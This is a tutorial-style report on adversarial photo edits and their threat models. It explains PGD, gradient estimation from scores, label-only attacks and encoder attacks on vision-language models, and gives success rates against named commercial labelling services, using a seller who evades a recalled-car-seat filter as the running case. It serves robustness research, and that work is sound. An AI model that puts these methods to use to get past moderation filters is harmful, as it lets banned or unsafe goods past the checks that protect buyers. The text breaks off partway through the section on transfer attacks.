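# Threat models for adversarial photo edits: attacker access, background pixels and perturbation budgets

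## Threat models and the submitted photo

An adversarial photo edit is a change to an image that makes a computer vision system misread it. The system is often an image classifier, which assigns each photo to one of a fixed set of categories. The edit can be anything from a faint pattern over the whole picture to a sticker or a new backdrop. The idea predates modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists early cases from 1988 and, against spam filters, from 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial inputs against neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers today.

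A threat model explicitly specifies what the editor wants from the system, what they know about it, which changes they are free to make, and which photo they start from. The same edit can be a serious threat to one system and irrelevant to another, depending largely on these four things.

In an invented example, an online marketplace bans a child car seat after the manufacturer recalls it. Every seller uploads a photo with their listing, and a classifier checks it. If the output is "recalled seat", the marketplace rejects the listing. Otherwise, the listing goes live. One seller wants to sell one of these seats. The seller can edit the photo before uploading it, but has no access to the classifier's internals and learns only whether the marketplace accepted the listing. Buyers must still be able to see the seat in the edited photo. Marketplace staff don't routinely check photos, but they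 may open a listing later, for instance after a complaint.

### From pixels to a loss

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In the common format, these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A colour photo 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers.

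The classifier is a mathematical function that takes this list and returns one score per category. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe a model as a parametric function, whose form is fixed in advance and whose parameters (the "weights") are set by a learning algorithm that analyses many example inputs paired with the right outputs. A last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Suppose the marketplace's classifier gives the seller's unedited photo a raw score of 3 for "recalled seat" and 0 for "anything else". The softmax turns these scores into about 95% and 5%, and the marketplace rejects the listing.

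A loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct answer. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. When the model assigns 95% to the correct category, "recalled seat", the loss is about 0.05. If an edit changed the raw scores to 0 for the correct category and 2 for the other, the correct category's probability would fall to 12% and the loss would rise to about 2.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photo to raise it. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each of the photo's 150,528 values slightly would increase the loss.

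### What counts as an adversarial example

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defined adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt this wording because it focuses on the person who supplied the input and doesn't require the image itself to be special in any way. They note that much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered version of an image that the model had handled correctly. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, observed that researchers had no standard definition and that usage had shifted.

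Official texts have not settled the definition. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and elsewhere they add that it resembles the original by some measure of distance. NIST has corrected the file since March 2025 and noted a further error for a future revision, but its publication page lists no later edition. European law is closer to the broad definition. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and names adversarial examples in brackets. That duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

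The choice of definition matters when the seller edits nothing. Suppose the seller photographs the seat from twenty angles and uploads the one photo that the classifier misreads. That photo is an adversarial example under the broad definition, since somebody designed it to produce the error. It may not be one under the glossary's wording, because nobody modified anything. If an honest seller's blurry photo happens to get past the filter, that is an ordinary mistake under the broad definition, which requires intent. This report uses "adversarial example" in the broad sense from here on, which suits a security question better because the recalled seat is on sale whether or not anyone edited the photo.

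### The four parts of a threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks in much the same way, although their glossary has no entry for "threat model". Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, use the term more narrowly to mean the set of images that an attacker may produce from a given image, which covers only the permitted changes. Gilmer and colleagues ask separately where the starting image comes from, a question that deserves its own heading for anyone who takes their own photos.

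Carlini and colleagues point out that, without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust is either impossible to test or trivially false. For example, if nothing limits what an attacker may submit, they can stop a classifier from detecting a car seat by replacing the photo with one of a teapot.

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's output differs from the correct category y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output equals y*, the particular wrong category the attacker wants. For the seller the two goals are the same, because the marketplace's classifier has only two possible outputs. They would differ if the marketplace sorted photos into a thousand product types and banned several of them, since getting a car seat mistaken for a hunting knife, another banned product, would not help the seller. The direction of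 the error also matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. If the marketplace instead faced a prankster who uploaded harmless photos built to trigger rejections and swamp the staff who handle appeals, it would have to measure false alarms, because the rate of missed seats would not show whether that attack was working.

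A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it; Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and each image submitted, together with the answer received, is one query. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps because the marketplace built its filter on an image model that anyone can download. The seller in the invented case is a black-box attacker who learns only whether each photo was accepted or rejected. The seller's practical problem is how many uploads it takes to find an edit that works, and whether the marketplace notices first. With a leaked copy of the weights, the same seller could search for an edit offline and upload only once, so the marketplace would need to know whether a working edit exists at all.

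How much an attacker may change a photo depends heavily on who will look at it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The viewers are on the pirate's side and tolerate odd cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. In another case, someone posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them, and the viewer is a neutral third party. Buyers on the marketplace are roughly similar to these viewers. They want to see what they are paying for, and a strange backdrop does the seller little harm unless it puts them off. The seller may therefore change a great deal as long as the seat stays visible.

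Without that last condition, the seller could post a photo of a closed cardboard box and describe the seat in the text. The classifier would be correct to find no seat in the picture, but the banned seat would still be for sale, so the marketplace would do better to check the text. Gilmer and colleagues treat such a shortcut as a sign that the study of classifier errors may be missing something important about that system's security.

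The starting image is the photo before any edit. In most experiments, a researcher draws it from a test set and the attacker has to use it. Gilmer and colleagues mention an older distinction from spam research between a spammer who wants to get any message through a filter and one who needs a particular message to arrive. The seller resembles the first, because any clear photo of the seat will do, and if one is a bad starting point, the seller can take another in ten seconds. If the marketplace required the manufacturer's catalogue picture, the seller would resemble the second. A classifier that resisted edits to 99 of every 100 photos of the seat would be quite a good defence if the seller had to use the catalogue picture, but a weak one if the seller could keep taking new photos.

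### The standard formula and its budget

Most experiments on adversarial images settle these choices in one particular way, which fits in a line:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The symbols mean the following.

- x is the original photo, written as a list of colour values, and y is its correct category.
- δ (delta) is the perturbation, a list of the same length that holds the amount added to each value. The edited photo is x + δ.
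- f is the classifier, so f(x + δ) stands for its scores on the edited photo.
- L is the loss, which is high when those scores put little probability on y.
- ‖δ‖ₚ is the norm of δ, its overall size as a single number, and p marks the way of measuring it.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest size the threat model allows. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, call it the perturbation budget.

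The attacker searches all edits no larger than ε for the one that makes the classifier most wrong. The edited pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result is not a valid image.

Three norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed by any amount.

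A common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A pixel with red, green and blue at 200, 120 and 40 could become 208, 112 and 48. Jordan and colleagues give 8/255 as typical for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photos, and 0.3 (about 76 steps) for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Several of the defences that Dong and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which has larger photos, were designed for 16/255.

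The norms can rank the same two edits in opposite orders. Shifting each of the photo's 150,528 values by 8 steps gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or 0.03, and an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, more than thirty times the budget, but an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7 and an ℓ0 norm of 3. A budget therefore needs a stated norm. Carlini and colleagues hold published attacks to the norm and limit that a defence states. If a defence claims to withstand edits up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, an edit outside that limit may teach researchers something useful, but it does not refute the claim.

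The formula uses a maximum because an average can hide rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, but someone who searches for the failure may find it. Researchers usually can't find the exact maximum, so they approximate it with methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient. When such an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A smaller problem is that high loss is usually a good proxy for error, but not always. With three or more categories, the edit with the highest loss may leave the right answer on top at 40%, with its two rivals at 30% each, while another edit with a lower loss puts a wrong answer first at 50%, ahead of the right answer at 45%.

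Researchers can also set no budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Dong and colleagues include both fixed-budget and smallest-perturbation attacks. A fixed budget leads more directly to robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every defence paper they surveyed had the attacker start with an image drawn from the data and make a norm-bounded change to it. They argue that these rules match no concrete security problem they could identify. The seller, by contrast, chooses the photo and has no reason to stop at 8 steps per colour value. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", but defend it as precise enough to build on. They add that a model which fails under small perturbations will almost certainly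 fail under more realistic rules too. That is plausible if the realistic attacker can do at least everything the laboratory attacker can. The seller has more freedom over the photo but knows far less about the model, so a failure in a white-box test shows that a damaging edit exists, but not whether this seller could find it.

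## White-box attackers: full access to the model

White-box access covers several kinds of information, and an attacker can have some without the others, though researchers often treat it as a single condition. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) separate what an attacker knows about the model, its data, its training and its defences. They rank one piece of information above another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first. For example, an attacker who sees the classifier's scores can work out its answer by picking the highest, but can't recover the scores from the answer alone.

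### What full access includes

The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. An attacker cannot compute the target's gradient from the architecture alone, because the same architecture with different weights is a different classifier. Knowing the architecture mainly helps an attacker build a similar substitute model.

With the model's architecture and weights, the seller could compute the classifier's scores and gradient for any photo without uploading it. The training data would then matter much less, since the gradient depends only on the photo, the chosen category and the trained model.

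Preprocessing is any change made to a photo before it reaches the network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, kept only the central 224 by 224 and rescaled the colour values. An attacker who didn't know about the crop could waste part of an edit on the 16-pixel border that never reaches the classifier.

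Some preprocessing also hides the gradient. If the marketplace rounded every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change to the photo would usually leave the rounded values the same, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Carlini and colleagues describe a workaround in which the attacker runs the real preprocessing step when computing the score, but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This can work well when the step's output is close to its input, as with a mild noise filter.

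The last item is the defence, if there is one. It might be a detector that rejects suspicious photos, a random element in the processing, or a special training method. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker knows about it. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each photo meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the classifier's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

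An attacker who has only some of these items has grey-box access. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies classifiers that keep adjusting their weights to the photos they receive after deployment. The attacker has the architecture and the starting weights, for instance from a public download, but not the adjustment method, its settings or the resulting weights. The attacker submits edited images to influence the adjustments, so that the classifier misreads other people's images that carry a chosen visual pattern. Nguyen and Nguyen report success rates of around 90%, so a missing item doesn't necessarily stop an attack.

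### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Attackers with white-box access usually compute their edits with PGD. For ℓ∞ budgets, Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. With a budget of ε, it works as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every colour value in the photo, keeping each value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the classifier on the result and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
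3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Raise a colour value by a small step α if its entry is positive, and lower it by α if its entry is negative.
4. If a value is now more than ε away from the original photo, move it back to the edge of the budget.
5. If a value is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
6. Go back to step 2 and repeat, typically for tens or hundreds of rounds.

Steps 2 to 5 fit in one line, where xₜ is the photo after t rounds:

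xₜ₊₁ = clip to [0, 1] of ( clip to [x − ε, x + ε] of ( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ) )

Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2/255 and one red value in the seller's photo is 200. The random start raises it to 203. If the gradient for that value stays positive, the next two steps raise it to 205 and then 207. The third step would take it to 209, so the attack clips it to 208, the highest value within the budget. A highlight with a value of 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum for any pixel, even though the budget would allow 260.

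The attack uses the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately. Changing a value that has a weak effect on the loss doesn't reduce how much a stronger one can change, so the attacker can change both by the full amount allowed. The steps are small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current photo, and the best direction can change after a short move.

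The random start helps the attack avoid spots where the gradient is misleading. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%, and that using at least ten starting points works well. Without the random start, PGD is nearly identical to an older attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). The original fast gradient sign method takes only one step, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

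They also suggest checking whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of rounds and seeing if it succeeds more often. At 8/255 on ImageNet, white-box attacks generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 rounds, although a few cases have needed a million.

### Why small changes add up

A toy classifier shows how 150,528 barely visible changes can have a large combined effect. It multiplies each of the photo's colour values by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "recalled seat" if the total is above 0. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the seller's unedited photo scores +4.

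The gradient of this score with respect to a colour value is just that value's weight. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative one. Each change then lowers the score by 0.001 × ε. At ε = 8/255, the total is

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

The score falls from +4 to about −0.72, so the classifier mislabels the photo. This calculation ignores clipping. Black pixels can't be made darker, or white pixels lighter, so the attack would lower the score somewhat less on a photo with large black or white areas.

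A budget of 4/255 would move the score by only 2.36 and leave the photo correctly classified. The attack starts to work at a budget just under 7/255. Whether the toy classifier is robust on this photo therefore depends on which of two common budgets the attacker has.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If the attacker flips a coin to decide whether to move each value up or down by 8 steps, most of the effects cancel out. The typical change in the score is 0.001 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.012, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the change from the deliberate edit. The attacker uses the weights to find the right direction for each value.

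This comparison can also test attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes trying an attack on a modified version of the defence that researchers can make easier or harder to break. If the attack does no better than random perturbations on this version, that is strong evidence that the attack is poor, so its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence is robust.

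Unlike the toy classifier, real networks are nonlinear and have weights of different sizes. The toy classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so a single signed step of size ε from the original photo finds the best possible edit. A deep network's gradient changes as the photo changes, so PGD has to keep recomputing it.

### Are white-box attacks realistic?

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes white-box attacks as unrealistic against most real-world systems, because operators usually guard their model's parameters closely. The paper offers this as background and doesn't test it, but it fairly describes the seller's position. The marketplace has no reason to publish its filter, and someone trying to sell one car seat is unlikely to break into its servers.

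Fenaux and colleagues test whether it helps an operator to conceal the presence or absence of a defence against adversarial examples. Their attackers never see the target model and compute each edit on a substitute instead. Across nine attacks and 181 models, the edits worked better when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended. With a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, undefended targets lost 33.2 percentage points of accuracy on average to edits from undefended substitutes, but at most 8.2 points to edits from defended ones. Defended targets lost 1.7 points to edits from undefended substitutes and up to 4.4 points to edits from defended ones. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is defended.

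Fenaux and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure by comparing a game in which the attacker and defender choose their models at the same time with one in which the defender announces its choice first. For one of the attacks on ImageNet, a defender that openly uses a defended model misclassifies 36.41% of attacked images. If it instead hides its choice and uses an undefended model about 22% of the time, it misclassifies 36.07%.

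Over all nine attacks and both datasets, the defender lost between 0 and 1.04 percentage points from disclosure. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. The direction seems right, but the effect is small, and an operator would have to run an undefended model part of the time to benefit from secrecy. The experiment also doesn't measure how much hiding the weights would help, and weights give an attacker far more information than one yes-or-no fact.

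The claim that white-box attacks are unrealistic is weaker when a model's weights are public. Many capable image models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Fenaux and colleagues themselves collected their models from public repositories. If the marketplace used one of these models unchanged, the seller would only need to find out which one.

Models that run on a user's own device are a less clear case. If the marketplace built its filter into its phone app to warn sellers before they upload, the seller's phone would hold a copy of the weights. The seller might still have to get past encryption or other protections to gain white-box access, but the marketplace would no longer control every copy.

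### Public encoders inside private systems

Many systems combine public and private parts. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, usually contains a vision encoder. This network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the image shows. A language model then uses the embedding and the user's question to write an answer.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open vision-language models through their encoders alone. They call this white-box, but the attack uses nothing from the language model, so it requires only grey-box access. In the targeted version, they took 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photos and edited the first photo in each pair until its embedding was close to the second's. In the untargeted version, they moved the photo's embedding as far as possible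 from the original. Both versions ran for 50 rounds of I-FGSM.

A separate language model then judged whether the description of the edited photo matched the target (for targeted attacks) or differed from the original description (for untargeted attacks). The table shows success rates averaged over four runs. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 colour steps, and 0.20 is 51 steps.

| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Untargeted, ε = 0.20 |
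|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

The attack also needed little compute. The encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

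The untargeted figures may be somewhat too high. Zini and colleagues report no control with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how often the judge would have marked two descriptions of an essentially intact photo as different. Their published algorithm keeps each edit within the budget but has no step that keeps the final colour values between 0 and 1, so some edited images may not be possible to save as ordinary photos.

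A marketplace might take a public encoder and train only a small private classifier on top. The seller could then choose a photo that the marketplace accepts, such as one of a pram, and edit the car seat photo until its embedding resembled the pram photo's. Zini and colleagues didn't test such a system. They attacked models whose exact encoder they had, and they leave transfer between different models to future work. A marketplace that retrained the encoder as well might be harder to attack this way.

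Access to the rest of the model can still be valuable. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the attacker complete knowledge of a vision-language model and try to make it produce one chosen response whatever the user asks. On InternVL-2.5, ordinary PGD achieved this 93% of the time for the question used during the attack, but only 4% of the time for questions unrelated to the image. When they also steered the language model's attention, which sets how much each part of the input influences the answer, the rate for unrelated questions rose to 96%. An attacker with access only to the encoder couldn't use this method, although a seller who just wants a photo to be misread may not need it.

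### Testing for the worst case

Another reason to test against white-box attackers, even if none ever appears, is that secrets can leak. Carlini and colleagues say a secret should be easy to replace and hard to extract, and a model's weights do rather poorly on both counts. Replacing them means training a new model, which is slow and expensive, and edits that fooled the old model may well fool the new one too. Queries also reveal something about how the model behaves.

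An attacker who has the weights can also ignore them and run any black-box attack on their own copy of the model. A classifier that withstands every possible white-box attack within a budget therefore withstands every black-box attack within that budget, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack.

A black-box test can miss weaknesses that a white-box attacker can exploit. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face classifier with a defence called MID under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three of these use gradients, and the fourth, Square, uses only the classifier's outputs. The classifier was 95.0% accurate on unedited photos. With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), its accuracy was 88.8% under Square but only 0.9% under the untargeted gradient attack. Its overall robust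 accuracy was 0%, because each of the 1,024 test photos was misclassified under at least one of the four attacks.

Someone who had run only Square would have thought this classifier highly robust. The 88.8% measures how the classifier did against one particular attacker who lacked the weights, not how it would do if the weights leaked or against a better black-box attack.

Sometimes a model appears to do better against the stronger attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. Suppose the marketplace reports that its filter still recognises 70% of car seat photos under PGD, but only 40% under an attack that relies on queries alone. A white-box attacker could also run the query attack, so the filter's true white-box accuracy can't be higher than 40%. PGD failed to find some edits that fool the filter, perhaps because it got stuck or because the defence hides the gradient.

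Likewise, a model shouldn't do better against an untargeted attacker, who accepts any error, than against a targeted one. It also shouldn't do better when the budget grows, because every edit allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one. Yet in the targeted results of Zini and colleagues, the attack's success rate on Granite-Vision fell slightly, from 47.1% to 45.9%, when the budget doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. The drop is within the variation between runs and may be noise, but the attack gained nothing from the larger budget. This is a reason to be cautious about their description of Phi-3.5-Vision as "highly robust". The low targeted rates for that model could reflect a weak attack, especially as untargeted edits changed its descriptions at least 93% of the time.

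When an inversion appears, Carlini and colleagues advise examining the images on which only the weaker attack succeeded to find out why the stronger one failed. A test with no inversion may still be unsound, since all the attacks may have been weak. Faulty tests have been common. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work by Carlini, Athalye and Wagner showed to be less robust than first reported.

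### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for white-box robustness, tests defended models with AutoAttack. Its ImageNet track uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the budget that broke the toy classifier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 30 defended ImageNet models. On average, they classified 73.1% of unedited images correctly, and 46.7% under attack.

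The strongest models do much better than this average. Reznik and colleagues tested four high-performing models, two of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, on the same 1,000 ImageNet photos. All four had gone through adversarial training, meaning they learned from adversarial examples made during training, here with three steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255. The attacks in the table use the same budget.

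| Model | Unedited photos | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even Swin-L gets more than a third of the photos wrong under AutoAttack, compared with a fifth under no attack. Error rates are 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points higher under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD, so testing with PGD alone slightly overestimates robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack is also only an upper limit on robustness.

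This robustness comes with lower accuracy on unedited images. Bunzel compared each defended ImageNet model with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture and found that the defended ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The lower accuracy would affect every photo on a marketplace, including those from honest sellers, but the marketplace would benefit from the defense only when somebody attacks. Carlini and colleagues accept that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm. Attacks on the marketplace's filter may well be rare, but a missed listing could put a child in a recalled seat.

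## Black-box attackers: queries and substitute models

A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, but can estimate it from the target's outputs, or compute a gradient on a substitute model and hope that the resulting edit also fools the target. How well either method works depends on how much the attacker can learn from the target, which varies widely among the systems that researchers call black boxes.

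### What the target reveals

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) described three settings and matched each to a commercial service of the time. In the query-limited setting, the attacker receives a probability for every category but can submit only a limited number of images. Their example was Clarifai's filter for unsafe images, which cost at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

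In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores only for the top few categories. Google Cloud Vision, an image-labeling service, worked this way. Its "confidence scores" did not add up to 1, and the number of labels varied from photo to photo. In the label-only setting, the attacker sees category names but no scores, like someone who uploads a picture to Google Photos and looks at the tags. Later papers often call this "hard-label" or "decision-based" access.

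Some attackers cannot query the target at all. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who writes malware but can't test it against the victim's scanner. It also describes the opposite case, a model that runs in encrypted form on the attacker's hardware, where the attacker can't see the weights but can make unlimited queries. The seller would have this kind of access if the marketplace's phone app contained an encrypted copy of the filter.

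### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a filter gives an image of three grey pixels a score of 0.60 for "recalled seat" and rejects anything above 0.50. The attacker sees the score but not the weights. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives a score of 0.604, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.596. The scores differ by 0.008 and the pixel values by 0.02, so the score rises by about 0.4 per unit of brightness. The same test on the other two pixels gives −0.2 and +0.1. After six queries, the attacker knows to darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second.

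On a photo with 150,528 colour values, this method would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the values at once by random amounts. The attacker adds a random pattern to the photo and queries the filter, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. The estimate is

average over all patterns u of: u × [F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)] / 2σ

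where F is the score and σ sets the size of the trial changes. In the three-pixel example, let σ be 0.01 and let the first pattern raise every pixel. The two scores are 0.603 and 0.597, so this pattern gets a weight of 0.3. Another pattern raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. Its scores are 0.607 and 0.593, which gives a weight of 0.7. The average of 0.3 × (1, 1, 1) and 0.7 × (1, −1, 1) is (0.5, −0.2, 0.5).

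The true gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), so the estimate gets the magnitudes wrong. But all three signs are right after four queries, and PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs. This was partly luck, because if the other pattern had raised the first two pixels and lowered the third, the estimate would have had the wrong sign for the second pixel.

More patterns make such errors rarer, and Ilyas and colleagues used 50 trial images per gradient. The attacker can also tolerate many errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite earlier findings that an attacker who gets the sign right for only the 20–30% of values with the largest gradients can succeed more than 70% of the time.

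They tested their attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.05. The target for each photo was a randomly chosen wrong category. They used 1,000 photos in the first two settings below and 100 in the last.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label | 90% | 2,700,000 |

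An attacker who sees only the top label and its score can't start from the original photo, because the service doesn't return a score for the target category there. The attacker instead starts from a photo of the target category and changes it towards the original in small steps, while making sure the service still returns the target category. Ilyas and colleagues used this method on Google Cloud Vision. They started with a photo of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like skiers and was within 0.1 of the original ski photo. The service labelled the final picture "dog" with 91% confidence.

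Without any scores, they measured progress by making 50 slightly noisy copies of each trial image and counting how many received the target label. The further an image is inside the target category, the more of its copies keep the label. Estimating one gradient uses 50 trial images with 50 copies each, so it takes around 2,500 queries. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with only the top label.

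### Attacks that use only the label

A small change to an image switches its label only near the decision boundary, the line in the space of images where the classifier's answer changes, so an attacker who sees only labels learns little from most small changes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the main reason label-only attacks are hard. Many newer attacks therefore measure the distance to the boundary. The attacker chooses a direction, meaning up or down for each pixel, and searches for the distance at which the label changes. If each query halves the search interval, ten queries can find that distance to within about a thousandth of the starting interval.

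In the three-pixel example, darkening all three pixels lowers the score by 0.3 per unit, so the answer changes at a distance of 0.33. If the attacker brightens the second pixel and darkens the others, it changes at 0.14. From the shorter distance, the attacker can infer that brightening the second pixel was right, even though they never saw a score. On real photos, attackers try reversing the direction of change for large blocks of pixels first and then for smaller ones.

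Liu, Zhang and colleagues mainly improve the starting direction. Their attack builds a first pattern from the photo's own mix of coarse and fine detail, without any queries, and then flips patches of pixels that already move together. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the predicted label changed at an average distance of 0.078 (20 colour steps) along this first pattern, compared with 0.363 (93 steps) for random noise.

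The table shows how often the self-adjusting version of their attack succeeded within a given number of queries. It also includes HopSkipJump, an older label-only attack, and a large version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The perturbation budget is 0.05 in each case, and any wrong label counts as success.

| Attack and target | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
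| HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues on ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues on CLIP | 39.5% | 50.0% | 78.5% |

With a limit of 3,000 queries, the new attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 200 test photos, using a median of 39 queries. This figure is not directly comparable to the 2.7 million queries of 2018, because Ilyas and colleagues had to reach one particular wrong category out of a thousand, which is far harder than reaching any wrong category. The new attack was considerably less effective against an ImageNet model defended by adversarial training, succeeding on only 48.5% of photos within 1,000 queries.

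Liu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked four commercial labelling services with the same budget. The attack succeeded on every test photo at Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, on 90% at Baidu and on 75% at Tencent, with about 20 queries per success. Doubling the budget to 0.1 raised the success rate to 99% at Baidu and 97% at Tencent.

Part of the reason commercial services are easier to fool than a standard research model may be the way they label photos. Google's service labelled the edited ski photo from 2018 both "dog" and "dog like mammal". If swapping one such label for the other counts as a success, the service hasn't really misidentified anything. The seller needs a larger error, because the filter has to stop recognising the seat.

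### Why an edit can carry over from a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack such as PGD on a substitute model and submits the result to the target. The toy classifier from the previous section, whose weights all had the same size, can show when this works. A white-box edit with a budget of 8/255 lowered its score by 4.72, enough to turn a score of +4 negative.

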